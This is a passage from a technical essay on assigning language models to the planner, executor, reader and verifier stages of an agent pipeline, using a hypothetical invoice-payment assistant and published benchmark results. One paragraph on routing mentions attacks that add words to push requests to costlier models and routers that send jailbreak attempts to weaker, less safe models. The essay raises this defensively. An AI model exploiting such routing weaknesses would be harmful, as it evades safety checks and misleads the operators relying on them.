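The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of the time. Calculating a Shapley value requires a strong model that outperforms the weak one in every domain. GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 in some domains and worse in others, so Jiang and colleagues excluded that pair. Whether a model is strong can also depend on its partner. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.6 as executor completed 79.1% of tasks with GLM-5.1 as planner but 35.4% with GPT-5.4 as planner. On SWEBench-Lite, GLM-5.1 as executor fixed 72.0% of the bugs when the small GPT-OSS-20B wrote the plans, and 32.0% when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. A company that tested only one weak-strong pair might therefore blame a stage for a problem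 caused by two particular models working badly together.

The most important stage also depended on the task with older models. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided an agent into four parts for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. It tested all 16 ways of filling those parts with either the small model Llama-3-8B or a stronger model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, upgrading the action part contributed 66.0 points on formal mathematical proofs but only 7.1 on operating-system tasks, where upgrading the reasoning part contributed 45.8.

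Yang and colleagues also tested how much the choice of weak model matters. On a set of robot tasks, they replaced Llama-3-8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weak model and checked whether each pair of stronger models kept the same order by value. The order held in 92% of cases for reasoning, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The company should therefore use its present model as the weak one, because any upgrade would start from it.

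### What each upgrade costs

The same model costs more in some stages than in others, so upgrading the stage with the largest gain isn't always the best value. The executor rereads the growing record of tool results at every turn. In one FinanceBench run by Jiang and colleagues, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task and the executor read 239,071. Across all their teams, the median ratio of the executor's cost to the planner's was about six. By benchmark, it was 2.1 on MedAgentBench, 4.3 on SWEBench-Lite, 6.2 on FinanceBench, 10.2 on MCP-Atlas and 13.8 on IMO-AnswerBench.

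If the strong model costs the same multiple of the weak model's price in both stages, the executor upgrade costs more by about the same ratio. With the rented models on SWEBench-Lite, the planner upgrade raised accuracy by 25.3 points and the executor upgrade by 22.6, so each dollar spent on the planner raised accuracy nearly five times as much. With the Qwen models on FinanceBench, the price difference is irrelevant because a larger planner lowered the score.

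Mixing models sometimes saved a lot of money. On IMO-AnswerBench, Claude Opus 4.6 in both stages scored 80.2% at $1.283 per problem. Opus as planner with the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B as executor scored 80.6% at $0.108. On FinanceBench, the pair of Qwen models that scored 60.0% cost $0.009 per question, while the best pair of rented models scored 54.7%. These prices apply when a company rents graphics processors and keeps them busy with 1,000 tasks at once. Running one task at a time costs 1.9 times as much, and a company that handles a few hundred invoices a day would also pay for idle hours.

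With GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax-M2.7 executing, the mixed team fixed 76.2% of the SWEBench-Lite bugs, 8.0 points more than the best single-model team available at that cost. The paper also reports a gain of 44 points, but that is relative to an unlikely alternative in which some bugs go to an all-GPT team and the rest to an all-MiniMax team, in whatever proportion costs the same. On MCP-Atlas, the largest gain was 27.8 points over this kind of split, but 6.7 points over the best single-model team available at the same cost. Gains of seven or eight points are still worth having, and the mixed SWEBench-Lite team was also cheaper than the strongest single-model one.

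### The case for the planner

Other studies conclude that the planner limits performance in general. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, built a system for using websites. At every step its planner looks at a screenshot, updates the plan and states the next thing to do. An actor, their name for the executor, turns that into a click or some typing. A third model, the memory manager, finds useful examples from earlier tasks. Wu and colleagues enlarged one of the three at a time, using Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured success on three websites (Amazon, Google Maps and Allrecipes). They then fitted a line to each set of results:

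success rate (%) = α × log(parameters in billions) + β

| What they enlarged | Slope α | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 | 0.82 |
| Actor | 12.0 | 0.76 |
| Memory manager | 5.6 | 0.89 |
| All three together | 15.6 | 0.58 |

The fitted values make sense only if the logarithms are base 10, since natural logarithms would predict that a planner with 200 billion parameters succeeds more than 97% of the time. The slope is therefore the number of percentage points gained by making the model ten times as large. Enlarging only the planner helped about as much as enlarging every model, and Wu and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck.

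The lines are weak evidence for so general a conclusion. The line used as the benchmark for the others has an R² of only 0.58, meaning that it accounts for 58% of the variation. Each line is fitted to four model sizes, and the largest is a guess, because Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's only estimate is 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, a different model. A wrong guess would change all the slopes, though probably not their order, because every line uses the same four models. Straight lines also seem to fit the results poorly. If the parts that stayed fixed were all the same size, the team with every part at that size belongs to all four sets of results, so the four lines should meet there. Instead, the lines for the planner and for all three parts stay about five points apart over the whole range.

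The slopes are also narrower than Shapley values because they only show what each upgrade adds when the other two parts stay unchanged. The separate slopes add up to 33.6, more than twice the slope for enlarging all three parts together, so the gains must overlap heavily. These experiments don't show how much a larger actor adds once the planner is already large. Making the planner ten times as large adds only four points more than doing the same to the actor, so the actor could still be the better purchase if it were much cheaper to upgrade.

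A training experiment in the same paper points more directly to the planner. Wu and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter version and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on one part at a time. On Amazon, the team succeeded 56.1% of the time before this training. Training the planner raised that to 68.3% without making the model larger, while training the actor lowered it to 48.8%. Training the planner also beat training the actor by about seven points on both Coursera and Allrecipes, and the two tied on Google Maps.

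*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) reports an even larger effect. In its system, a manager model splits a computer task into subtasks, assigns them to up to four workers, each with its own virtual machine, and revises the plan as results come in. On 36 desktop tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 25.0% of the time alone and 58.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its manager.

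That comparison combines two changes, because the team that scored 25.0% had no manager. With the weakest manager tested, GPT-5.4-mini, the score was 33.3%. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with Opus 4.6 therefore gained 25.0 points, or nine tasks out of 36, and the rest of the improvement came from having a manager. Adding a planner can also lower performance. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested every combination of five agent components with an 8-billion-parameter model and found that a planning component had a Shapley value of −2.9 points on questions that draw on several articles and −5.7 on school arithmetic. The company should include a run without the planner in its tests.

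Koh and colleagues' results also allow a rough Shapley calculation for two upgrades: adding an Opus 4.6 manager and replacing the small worker with a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B. The small worker completed 9 of the 36 tasks alone and 21 with the manager. The larger worker completed 17 alone and 24 with the manager. The manager therefore adds 12 tasks with the small worker and 7 with the larger one, an average of 9.5. The larger worker adds 8 tasks without the manager and 3 with it, an average of 5.5. The manager contributes more, but the larger worker accounts for more than a third of the total gain.

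The strength of the manager mattered much less on the full benchmarks, where the larger Qwen model was always the worker. Koh and colleagues compared an Opus 4.6 manager with one that ran on the same Qwen model as the workers. The Opus manager scored 3.6 points higher on desktop tasks and between 2.0 and 5.7 points higher on three sets of web tasks. On Odysseys, a benchmark of long web tasks, the single agent succeeded 8.5% of the time, the team with the Qwen manager 32.0% and the team with the Opus manager 34.0%. Nearly all of the gain over the single agent came from dividing up the work, which needed no stronger model. These benchmarks contain 1,478 tasks in total, so they are better evidence than the results on 36 tasks.

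### Why the studies disagree

The planners in these studies do different jobs. In the two-stage teams of Jiang and colleagues, the planner writes a complete plan before the team calls any tools. Its instructions require it to name every tool and argument and to leave the executor no decisions. But if a document turns out to lack the expected figure, the executor has to react because the planner can't. The planner of Wu and colleagues sees the result of every click and chooses the next step, so the actor does little more than find the right button.

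Koh and colleagues found that when their manager could write a plan but never change it, success rose only from 25.0% to 27.8%, a single extra task. Success reached 47.2% with five revisions and 58.3% with ten. A planner that plans once, like the one in AgentCARD, would have seemed to add almost nothing on those tasks, even with one of the best models of the time.

Which stage limits performance also depends on where a study draws the line between planning and execution. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* used web tasks, as Wu and colleagues did, but found that the executor limited performance. To isolate the executor, it replaced the planner's output with plans derived from expert annotations. Those plans had about three steps, such as going to a page or setting a filter, and the executor needed about seven actions to carry them out. The executor had to decide which actions would complete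 each step, but the planner makes that decision in the system of Wu and colleagues, so both findings can be correct.

As a second test, the invoice company could substitute correct inputs in the same way. Staff would write correct payment plans for a few hundred invoices and give them to the executor. This requires only one pipeline run and shows the most that a better planner could achieve, but not whether any available model comes close to that.

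The limiting stage can also depend on whether a model's reasoning is switched on. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined a planner with executors of three sizes on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools. Without explicit reasoning, in which a model writes out its thoughts before it answers, a planner of 8 billion parameters scored 7.9% with the smallest executors and 13.3% with the largest. With reasoning, the same planner scored between 23.0% and 23.6% whatever the size of the executors. Żywot and colleagues conclude that such systems depend mainly on the planner. But switching on reasoning in the small planner improved the score more than moving to a planner four times as large. Reasoning in the planner added 0.6 seconds per question, compared with 6.1 seconds in the executors. A company should try changes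 to settings that add little time before it measures the value of a bigger model, because they can change which stage is limiting.

Dong and colleagues found that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor, which agrees with the studies that favour the planner. The evidence as a whole suggests that a stronger planner helps most when it can see results and revise its plan, or when one early choice decides the outcome, while a stronger executor helps most when it has to read long documents or make many decisions that the plan could not settle in advance. The invoice assistant's planner decides which bills to pay, and its executor makes a few simple bank payments. The planner is therefore more likely to limit performance, but this is only a reason to test it first.

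### How many tasks to test

Small tests can rank the same teams of models differently each time they are run. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to a planner, an executor and a verifier on 25 tasks, and repeated the experiment with different random seeds. The rankings of the 27 teams hardly agreed between repetitions, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.28, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. In 28.9% of cases, the same team's result on the same task changed between success and failure. One mixed team scored 26.7% and the all-Anthropic team 22.7%, a difference of only three successes (20 against 17) over three repetitions of 25 tasks.

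Kim and colleagues therefore ignored the exact ranking and averaged the results of all nine teams that had the same model in the same role. This uses every run to judge each model. They still couldn't tell which of the three planners was best, but the Anthropic model led as executor by about three points.

The smaller the difference between two teams, the more invoices the company needs to detect it. In the example where the stronger model halves each stage's errors, upgrading only the planner gives a reliability of 0.893 and upgrading only the executor gives 0.869. For that gap to be twice its standard error, each team would need nearly 1,400 invoices if the teams worked on different ones. Giving both teams the same invoices reduces the number, because the easy ones that both get right no longer add noise to the comparison. A gap of 40 points, like the one between the two mixed teams on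 FinanceBench, would meet the same standard with about ten questions per team. A sensible plan is to start with a hundred or so invoices, which is enough to detect a clearly limiting stage, and to continue only if the result is close and the prices make the choice matter.

The company should also keep some invoices aside to check its choice, since the team that scores best in a test has usually benefited from some luck. Jiang and colleagues picked the most accurate team on half of the tasks in each domain and scored it on the other half, using five random splits. The team they picked most often was also the best on the full set in four domains, and in FinanceBench it was second best by 1.8 points. This is encouraging, but the full set includes the tasks used to pick the team, and the check tested the choice of a whole team, not the Shapley values.

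### Measuring again after a model change

Newer models have surpassed every model in these studies, so the company can't simply copy the studies' conclusions. Jiang and colleagues expect the limiting stage in each domain to change more slowly than the ranking of teams, but their own results only partly support this. Upgrading the executor on FinanceBench added 34.3 points with small Qwen models and 6.0 with rented ones. On SWEBench-Lite, an upgrade that didn't help with one pair of models added 22.6 points with another. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* found that the best planning method also sometimes differed between models on the same benchmark.

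The company should therefore repeat the measurement whenever it changes a model or a provider updates one under the same name. To detect such updates, it needs to record the exact model version, instructions and prices used for each result, as Jiang and colleagues do for every task they run.

To repeat the test with three stages, the company can run its present pipeline and then put the new model into one stage at a time, which takes four runs instead of eight. This finds the best single upgrade but can miss upgrades that work only together. With the Qwen models on SWEBench-Lite, the larger executor alone lowered the score by 8.4 points, but it raised the score by 7.3 points once the larger planner was in place. A company that stopped after the first four runs would have installed only the larger planner and missed that gain. After each upgrade, the company should test the remaining upgrades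 again with the new model in place.

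## Choosing a model for every stage within a budget

Once the company has measured what each upgrade does, it can work out which ones to buy. The calculation is simplest when the stages form a series structure and fail independently. Replacing the model at one stage then multiplies the pipeline's reliability by p_new/p_old, whatever models the other stages use. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the upgrade is worth ln(p_new/p_old). Write mᵢ for the model at stage i, cᵢ(mᵢ) for its cost per task and B for the budget per task. The company chooses one model for each stage to

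maximise Σ ln pᵢ(mᵢ), subject to Σ cᵢ(mᵢ) ≤ B

Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, because it resembles packing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold.

Suppose that the company can buy these upgrades for the invoice assistant (the figures are invented):

| Upgrade | Reliability | Extra cost per invoice | Gain in log reliability | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.90 to 0.96 | $0.02 | 0.0645 | 3.2 |
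| Executor | 0.95 to 0.98 | $0.12 | 0.0311 | 0.26 |
| Reader | 0.99 to 0.995 | $0.02 | 0.0050 | 0.25 |

A cent spent on upgrading the planner gains more than twelve times as much as a cent spent on upgrading the executor or the reader. The executor upgrade gains six times as much as the reader upgrade but also costs six times as much, so the two upgrades are almost equally good value.

If a stage has several candidate models, the company should compare each one with the next cheaper one, not with the present model. Suppose a premium planner reaches 0.97 for $0.10 more than the present planner. Compared with the present planner, it gains 0.75 per dollar and seems better value than the executor upgrade. But moving up from the next cheaper planner, at 0.96, costs $0.08 and gains only 0.13 per dollar, so that upgrade should come last.

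The ranking doesn't determine how much to spend in total. The planner upgrade costs about $0.35 per additional correct invoice. After that, the executor and reader upgrades each cost a little over $4 per additional correct invoice. If a mishandled invoice takes ten minutes of staff time to correct, all three upgrades are probably worth buying.

Engineers make the same comparison for equipment. In *A Novel Measure of Component Importance Considering Cost for All-Digital Protection Systems*, Zhang, Huo and Kezunovic calculated how each component's failure rate affects the total cost of protecting a power line, including expected losses from failures. The protective relays and the merging units, which collect sensor readings, had the same Birnbaum importance. But relays cost twice as much, and even with a loss of $600,000 per failure, either less reliable relays or more reliable merging units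 would have lowered the total cost.

### Where ranking by gain per dollar fails

The company could buy upgrades in order of gain per dollar until the money runs out. This greedy method can fail because nobody can buy part of an upgrade. The eight possible combinations are:

| Upgraded stages | Extra cost per invoice | Pipeline reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.00 | 0.846 |
| Reader | $0.02 | 0.851 |
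| Planner | $0.02 | 0.903 |
| Reader and planner | $0.04 | 0.907 |
| Executor | $0.12 | 0.873 |
| Reader and executor | $0.14 | 0.878 |
| Planner and executor | $0.14 | 0.931 |
| All three | $0.16 | 0.936 |

With 14 cents to spend, the greedy method selects the planner upgrade and then the executor upgrade, which is the best choice and gives a reliability of 0.931. A small price cut can make the result worse. If the price of the reader upgrade falls from 2 cents to 1.9 cents, its gain per dollar rises to 0.265, just above the executor's 0.259, so the method selects the planner and the reader instead. The remaining 10.1 cents won't cover the executor upgrade, and reliability falls to 0.907.

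With so few combinations, the company can calculate them all and pick the best one it can afford. Standard knapsack software handles much larger problems.

Software that finds the exact optimum still needs sensible values for the upgrades. *BAMAS* (2025) solves a similar problem exactly, but it sets the values so that one model from a higher tier always outweighs any affordable combination of lower-tier models. It selects this pool of models before it determines how they will work together. Suppose the invoice company had $0.12 to spend and only the executor upgrade used a top-tier model. Under a rule like this, the company would buy the executor upgrade and reach 0.873, while the reader and planner upgrades would reach 0.907 for a third of the money.

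### Errors in the measured reliabilities

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, found that poor measurements cost a buyer more than poor optimisation. They studied a company that assigns one model to each kind of work, such as coding or customer support, under a shared budget. On 150 paid software tasks, using the available measurements to choose models earned about $1,000 more than using the best single model for everything. Knowing in advance which model would succeed on each task would have earned another $35,000. No real measurement could provide that knowledge, so the $35,000 is an upper limit on the value of better measurement.

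Their method for checking a choice needs only two calculations. The company first finds the best affordable combination from its measured reliabilities. It then sets the reliability of every model in that combination to the bottom of its plausible range, sets every other model's to the top, and calculates again. If the original combination still comes first, no reliabilities within those ranges could make another combination better.

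For the invoice assistant with $0.14 to spend, the original choice is to upgrade the planner and the executor. If each reliability could be wrong by half a point either way, this choice scores 0.917 in the second calculation, compared with 0.912 for upgrading the planner and the reader, so the choice stands. If each could be wrong by a full point, the scores are 0.903 and 0.912, and the company can't be sure which choice is better. Both combinations include the planner upgrade, so any further testing should focus on the executor and the reader. Estimating a reliability of 0.95 to within half a point takes about 7,600 invoices, although comparing two models on the same invoices takes fewer.

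More testing doesn't correct every error. If staff have been sending the difficult invoices to the better model, the company's records make that model look worse than it is. Running both models on a random sample removes this bias, but not the bias of a scoring method that consistently favours one model. Khosravi and Huo measured how much clicks misrepresented likes on a video platform, then applied errors of that size to a benchmark of language models. Their check confirmed only 1 of 210 choices. Clicks are a crude stand-in for a model that grades answers, but the errors Khosravi and Huo found in real graders were even larger.

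### Searching one stage at a time

The knapsack calculation also assumes that a model's reliability at each stage doesn't depend on which models fill the other stages. Experiments by Jiang and colleagues show that this is often false, so the company may have to test whole pipelines. The number of combinations grows quickly, reaching a million with ten models and six stages.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, developed a method called LLMSelector that avoids most of these tests. It relies on two assumptions:

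- Better work at one stage never makes the whole pipeline worse. In particular, the best model for a stage is the same whatever models fill the other stages, and installing it doesn't harm their work.
- Another language model, called the diagnoser, can judge whether a stage did its job by reading the stage's input and output.

LLMSelector starts with a randomly chosen model at every stage. It tries every candidate model at one stage on each training task, leaving the other stages unchanged. For each task, it keeps the model with the highest score, which combines the diagnoser's judgement with whether the pipeline's final answer was right. The best combination may differ between tasks, so LLMSelector adopts the most common one. It then moves to the next stage, and it stops when a full round changes nothing or the testing budget runs out.

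For each task, one round takes one trial per model per stage, or 60 trials in the example above instead of a million. Chen and colleagues prove that one round finds the best combination for the training tasks if each task has a single best combination. But they score answers only as right or wrong, so a task meets this condition only if exactly one combination solves it, and the proof doesn't cover easy tasks that many combinations solve. They also acknowledge that their assumptions about the stages don't always hold.

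They tested ten models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported gains of 5 to 70 percentage points over using the best single model at every stage. Gains were 5 to 11 points on four established benchmarks covering code, writing and factual questions. The two largest gains, 56 and 70 points, came from pipelines that looked up an entry in a table and then solved it.

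The 70-point gain came from an artificial test. For each question, the model had to find a specified small problem, such as "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", in a table of 200 and solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right problem but treated 10.9 as smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the comparison right but often picked the wrong problem. When each model did both steps, Gemini scored 30% and Claude scored 0%. When Claude found the problem and Gemini solved it, they scored 100%. The test shows that two models can have complementary weaknesses, but it is weak evidence of how much a company would gain from mixing current models.

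LLMSelector also ignores running costs. Among models that do a stage's job equally well, it has no reason to prefer the cheapest.

### When two upgrades pay only together

In the table test, a search that changed one stage at a time could also get stuck. Chen and colleagues tried a simpler search that judged each change only by the pipeline's final answers. When it reached GPT-4o mini at both stages, no single change improved accuracy, although Claude at the first stage and Gemini at the second would have been far better. Switching only the first stage to Claude didn't help because the second stage still solved the problem wrongly. LLMSelector got past this point because its diagnoser detected that Claude had found the right problem.

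The same can happen with the invoice assistant. Suppose that a new planner combines all of a supplier's invoices into one instruction, and that the old executor often pays only the first invoice in such an instruction. Suppose too that a new executor follows instructions exactly. The old planner sometimes leaves out the payment date, which the old executor usually guessed correctly but the new one doesn't guess at all. The share of invoices handled correctly might then be:

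| | Old executor | New executor |
|---|---|---|
| Old planner | 84% | 82% |
| New planner | 80% | 93% |

Each upgrade alone makes the pipeline worse, so a company that tests one change at a time keeps the old models and misses the nine-point gain from making both. Ranking upgrades by gain per dollar fails in the same way, because each one has a negative gain on its own.

A diagnoser might help if it recognises that the new planner's combined instructions are correct. But a plan's judged quality only weakly predicts task success, so the diagnoser could also mislead. Starting a second search from the pipeline with every new model installed is safer and cheaper. Here that search starts at 93%, and neither downgrade improves on it. With three or more stages, the company can also test every pair of upgrades, which takes three extra runs for three stages.

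Some greedy methods do have a guarantee. *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers building a group of agents one at a time, always adding the agent that contributes most. If each agent contributes less the later it is added, because the agents' knowledge overlaps, the final group is worth at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible group. This condition fits several agents attempting the same task better than it fits stages that depend on each other. In the table above, the second upgrade adds far more than the first, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

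### Minimising cost for a required quality

A company may know what reliability it needs but not what it should spend. With the independent upgrades in the earlier example, a reliability of 0.90 costs an extra 2 cents per invoice, and 0.93 costs an extra 14 cents. For this case, *SCOPE* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cheapest combination of models whose quality stays within a set limit of a reference pipeline's. The user chooses the reference pipeline, usually one with an expensive model at every stage, and sets the limit, which in the experiments was a loss of 1% of the reference pipeline's score.

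SCOPE begins its search with a combination that uses a cheap model at every stage, plus every combination that differs from it at one stage, or 89 in total for 23 models and four stages. It tries them all on one question, keeps the better half, doubles the number of questions and repeats until one combination has answered the whole test set. This gives a rough idea of costs and quality for little money.

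SCOPE then estimates a cost range and a quality range for every possible combination, including those it hasn't tried. It assumes that combinations with more models in common have more similar results. It picks the combination with the lowest possible cost among those that could still meet the quality requirement, and tests it one question at a time, starting with the questions whose results are most uncertain. It abandons a combination as soon as the ranges show that it is too inaccurate, or more expensive than the best one found so far. In one experiment, SCOPE abandoned 79% of its picks within 40 questions. Because it can change several stages at once, it can also find upgrades that work only together.

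Huang and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user sets, SCOPE returns a combination that meets the quality requirement on the test set. They also prove that the combination's excess cost over the cheapest acceptable one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of individual tests. Both proofs assume limits on how random the results are and on how much similar combinations can differ. For scores between 0 and 1, 0.5 is a safe value for the randomness setting, but the experiments used 0.001. The researchers also tuned the other limits until the search had something to try. The experiments are therefore better support for the method than the proofs are, because SCOPE never returned a combination below the required quality on the test sets.

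The experiments covered three data-processing tasks, with GPT-5.2 at every stage as the reference. On separate questions that SCOPE had not used in its search, the results were:

| Task | Cost per question, reference | Cost per question, SCOPE | Quality, reference | Quality, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries | 2.35 cents | 0.08 cents | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Converting data formats | 0.44 cents | 0.02 cents | 0.37 | 0.39 |
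| Filling in missing data | 0.43 cents | 0.01 cents | 0.74 | 0.88 |

The search for the first task cost about $30, which the savings would repay after some 1,300 questions. But the reference pipeline was easy to beat. Testing random combinations also reached 0.88 on the missing data, and it reached 0.51 on the data formats, well above SCOPE's score, though at over twice SCOPE's running cost. Much of the saving came from no longer using an expensive model where it didn't help. With the full search budget, SCOPE cut costs further, finding combinations that cost 84%, 54% and 21% less on the three test sets than the best acceptable ones from seven other methods.

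LLMSelector, one of those seven, rarely improved on the reference. But Huang and colleagues had removed its diagnoser because they had no measure of how well each stage did its job. They had also tested it on a task that involved cost, which Chen and colleagues didn't design it to consider.

A company that has fixed neither a budget nor a required quality needs to see the available trade-offs. *Which Model for Which Role?* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches for every combination of models that no other beats on both cost and quality. The method alternates between seeking higher quality and seeking lower cost, and uses each test result for both purposes. It also accounts for the higher cost of testing pipelines that are expensive to run. In experiments on recorded results from eight sets of tasks, it found most of the best combinations for 30% of the cost of testing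 everything. At 10% of the cost of testing everything, it found 98% of the best combinations on one set of tasks but 58% on another, so a short search can miss good options.

These methods all need test tasks with known answers. *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks* (2025) instead proposes learning from live tasks, by trying different models at each stage and adjusting the choice based on the observed successes and costs. That would be risky for an assistant that makes real payments.

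### Sending only hard inputs to the strong model

The company can use different models for different inputs to the same stage. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. A router picks a model based on the input, before any model answers. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the input goes to a stronger model if the answer seems poor.

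Either can make an expensive upgrade much better value. Suppose a quarter of the invoices, such as those for partial deliveries or in foreign currencies, account for four-fifths of the executor errors that the stronger model would prevent. If these invoices take no more work than the others, sending only them to the stronger executor costs an average of 3 cents per invoice instead of 12. This raises the executor's reliability from 0.95 to 0.974, a gain of 0.83 per dollar compared with 0.26 for the full upgrade. The improvement comes entirely from recognising the hard invoices, since sending a random quarter would leave the gain per dollar at 0.26.

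A simple router estimates the chance that the cheap model will succeed and uses the stronger one if that chance is below a threshold. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) makes this estimate from the cheap model's internal activity before it starts to answer, so the company must be able to read that model's internals. For invoices, a rule based on currency and delivery status might be enough.

A cascade can judge an actual answer instead of relying on a prediction, but *Doing More with Less* (2025) points out that the company sometimes has to pay for several answers to the same question. If the cheap model costs c per input, the strong one costs C, and the cascade passes a share e of the inputs to the strong model, the average cost is c + eC, plus the cost of judging the answers. A router that sends the same share to the strong model costs (1 − e)c + eC. A cascade would suit the reader or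 the planner, because the company can discard a poor record or plan. It wouldn't suit the executor, which can't make a payment with the cheap model and then try again with the strong one.

Routers often fail to recognise hard inputs. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers that chose among 13 leading models of 2025. The best improved accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5 alone, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several did worse than GPT-5 alone, and the commercial router OpenRouter, which chose from a different set of models, was 24.7% less accurate. In a separate test with 20 small models, two of the leading routers correctly answered only about 24% of the questions that at most three of the models could answer.

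The invoice company should therefore use one fixed model for the planner, where the upgrade costs only 2 cents, and consider routing for the executor. It should test the router as part of the pipeline, because a fraudster may be able to influence which model receives an invoice. Moslem and Kelleher describe attacks that add a few words to a request to send it to the more expensive model. They also describe a benchmark in which routers sent jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models. Routing on facts from the company's own records, such as whether it has received the full delivery, gives the sender less control than routing on the wording of the invoice.

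## When the verifier should get the stronger model

A verifier can raise the success rate only by catching a wrong result and sending it back. Its value therefore depends on how many errors it catches, how many correct results it rejects, and how often the second attempt succeeds.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose that the invoice assistant's executor prepares each payment, but the bank holds it until a verifier has compared it with the invoice and the company's orders. If the verifier rejects the payment, the pipeline processes the invoice once more, and the second result goes out unchecked. Let R be the pipeline's reliability without a verifier. Let d be the detection rate, which is the share of wrong payments that the verifier rejects, and f the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct payments that it rejects. If a second attempt succeeds as often as a first one, the success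 rate becomes

R(1 − f) + [Rf + (1 − R)d] × R

The first term is the correct payments that the verifier approves, and the square brackets contain everything it sends back.

Without a verifier, the pipeline gets 846 of 1,000 invoices right and 154 wrong. If d is 0.6 and f is 0.05, the verifier sends back 92 of the wrong payments and 42 of the correct ones, and approves the other 804 correct ones. The second attempt gets 84.6% of the 134 rejected invoices right, or about 114. The total correct is then about 918, so the success rate rises from 84.6% to 91.8%.

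This is probably too optimistic, because a planner that misread an invoice once will often misread it again. Suppose that second attempts succeed only 40% of the time after a real error, but 84.6% after a false rejection. The pipeline then recovers 37 of the 92 wrong payments and 36 of the 42 correct ones. The success rate is 0.877, which means more than half of the verifier's benefit is lost.

If s is the success rate of a retry after a detected error, the formula simplifies to

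gain from the verifier = (1 − R)(d × s − R × f)

A verifier makes the pipeline worse if d × s is less than R × f. With s at 0.4 and f at 0.05, this happens when it catches fewer than about 11% of errors. If s stayed at 0.4, even a verifier that caught every error and never rejected a correct payment would only raise the success rate to 0.908. The planner upgrade in the earlier example reaches 0.903 for 2 cents per invoice. For a verifier with a false rejection rate of 0.05 to match that success rate, about 41% of the pipeline's errors would have to be caught and corrected.

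The company could also give the rejected payments to its staff. If the staff got every one right, the success rate would be 0.939, but they would have to handle 134 of every 1,000 invoices, including 42 that were already correct.

### Why second attempts fail

A retry can fail even when the verifier's feedback is perfect. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a fixed program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success over three kinds of task ranged from 17.4% for the small model Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the task, 79% to 90% of the failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word.

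The 40% in the invoice example may therefore be too low for the strongest models and too high for many small ones. But an invoice verifier can rarely give feedback as exact as a word count, so even a strong model may correct fewer errors than it did in this experiment.

Changing the model that makes the second attempt can help more than clearing its memory. When Jiang, Liu and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation from stuck runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the model became 42.2 percentage points more likely to produce something new at the next step, but its final success rate rose by only 10.8 points, to 21.7%. In another test, they gave different small models the same first drafts to revise. Llama succeeded on 76% to 85% of the tasks, and the other three models succeeded on 8% to 34%. The invoice company could use a stronger model only for rejected invoices, about 13% of the total. If this raised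 s from 0.4 to 0.7, the success rate would rise from 0.877 to 0.904.

According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), earlier research found that models could repair an error once they knew where it was but couldn't find it themselves. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study of 14 open models that often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text from elsewhere, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. A company that uses one model as both planner and verifier should therefore run the verifier in a separate session and present the plan as someone else's work. The verifier should also report where the error is, not just that the plan is wrong.

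### A pilot with three stages

Jiang and colleagues ran AgentCARD's verifier pilot on MCP-Atlas. The verifier read the plan before the executor started, so it could catch a bad plan but not a bad tool call. They chose MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor because it had been the strongest executor with the rented planners, and tried GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 as planner and verifier. For comparison, they ran teams that used the same model in all three stages.

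| Planner | Verifier | Executor | Accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.3% | $0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 71.6% | $0.075 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.7% | $0.126 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72.4% | $0.029 |

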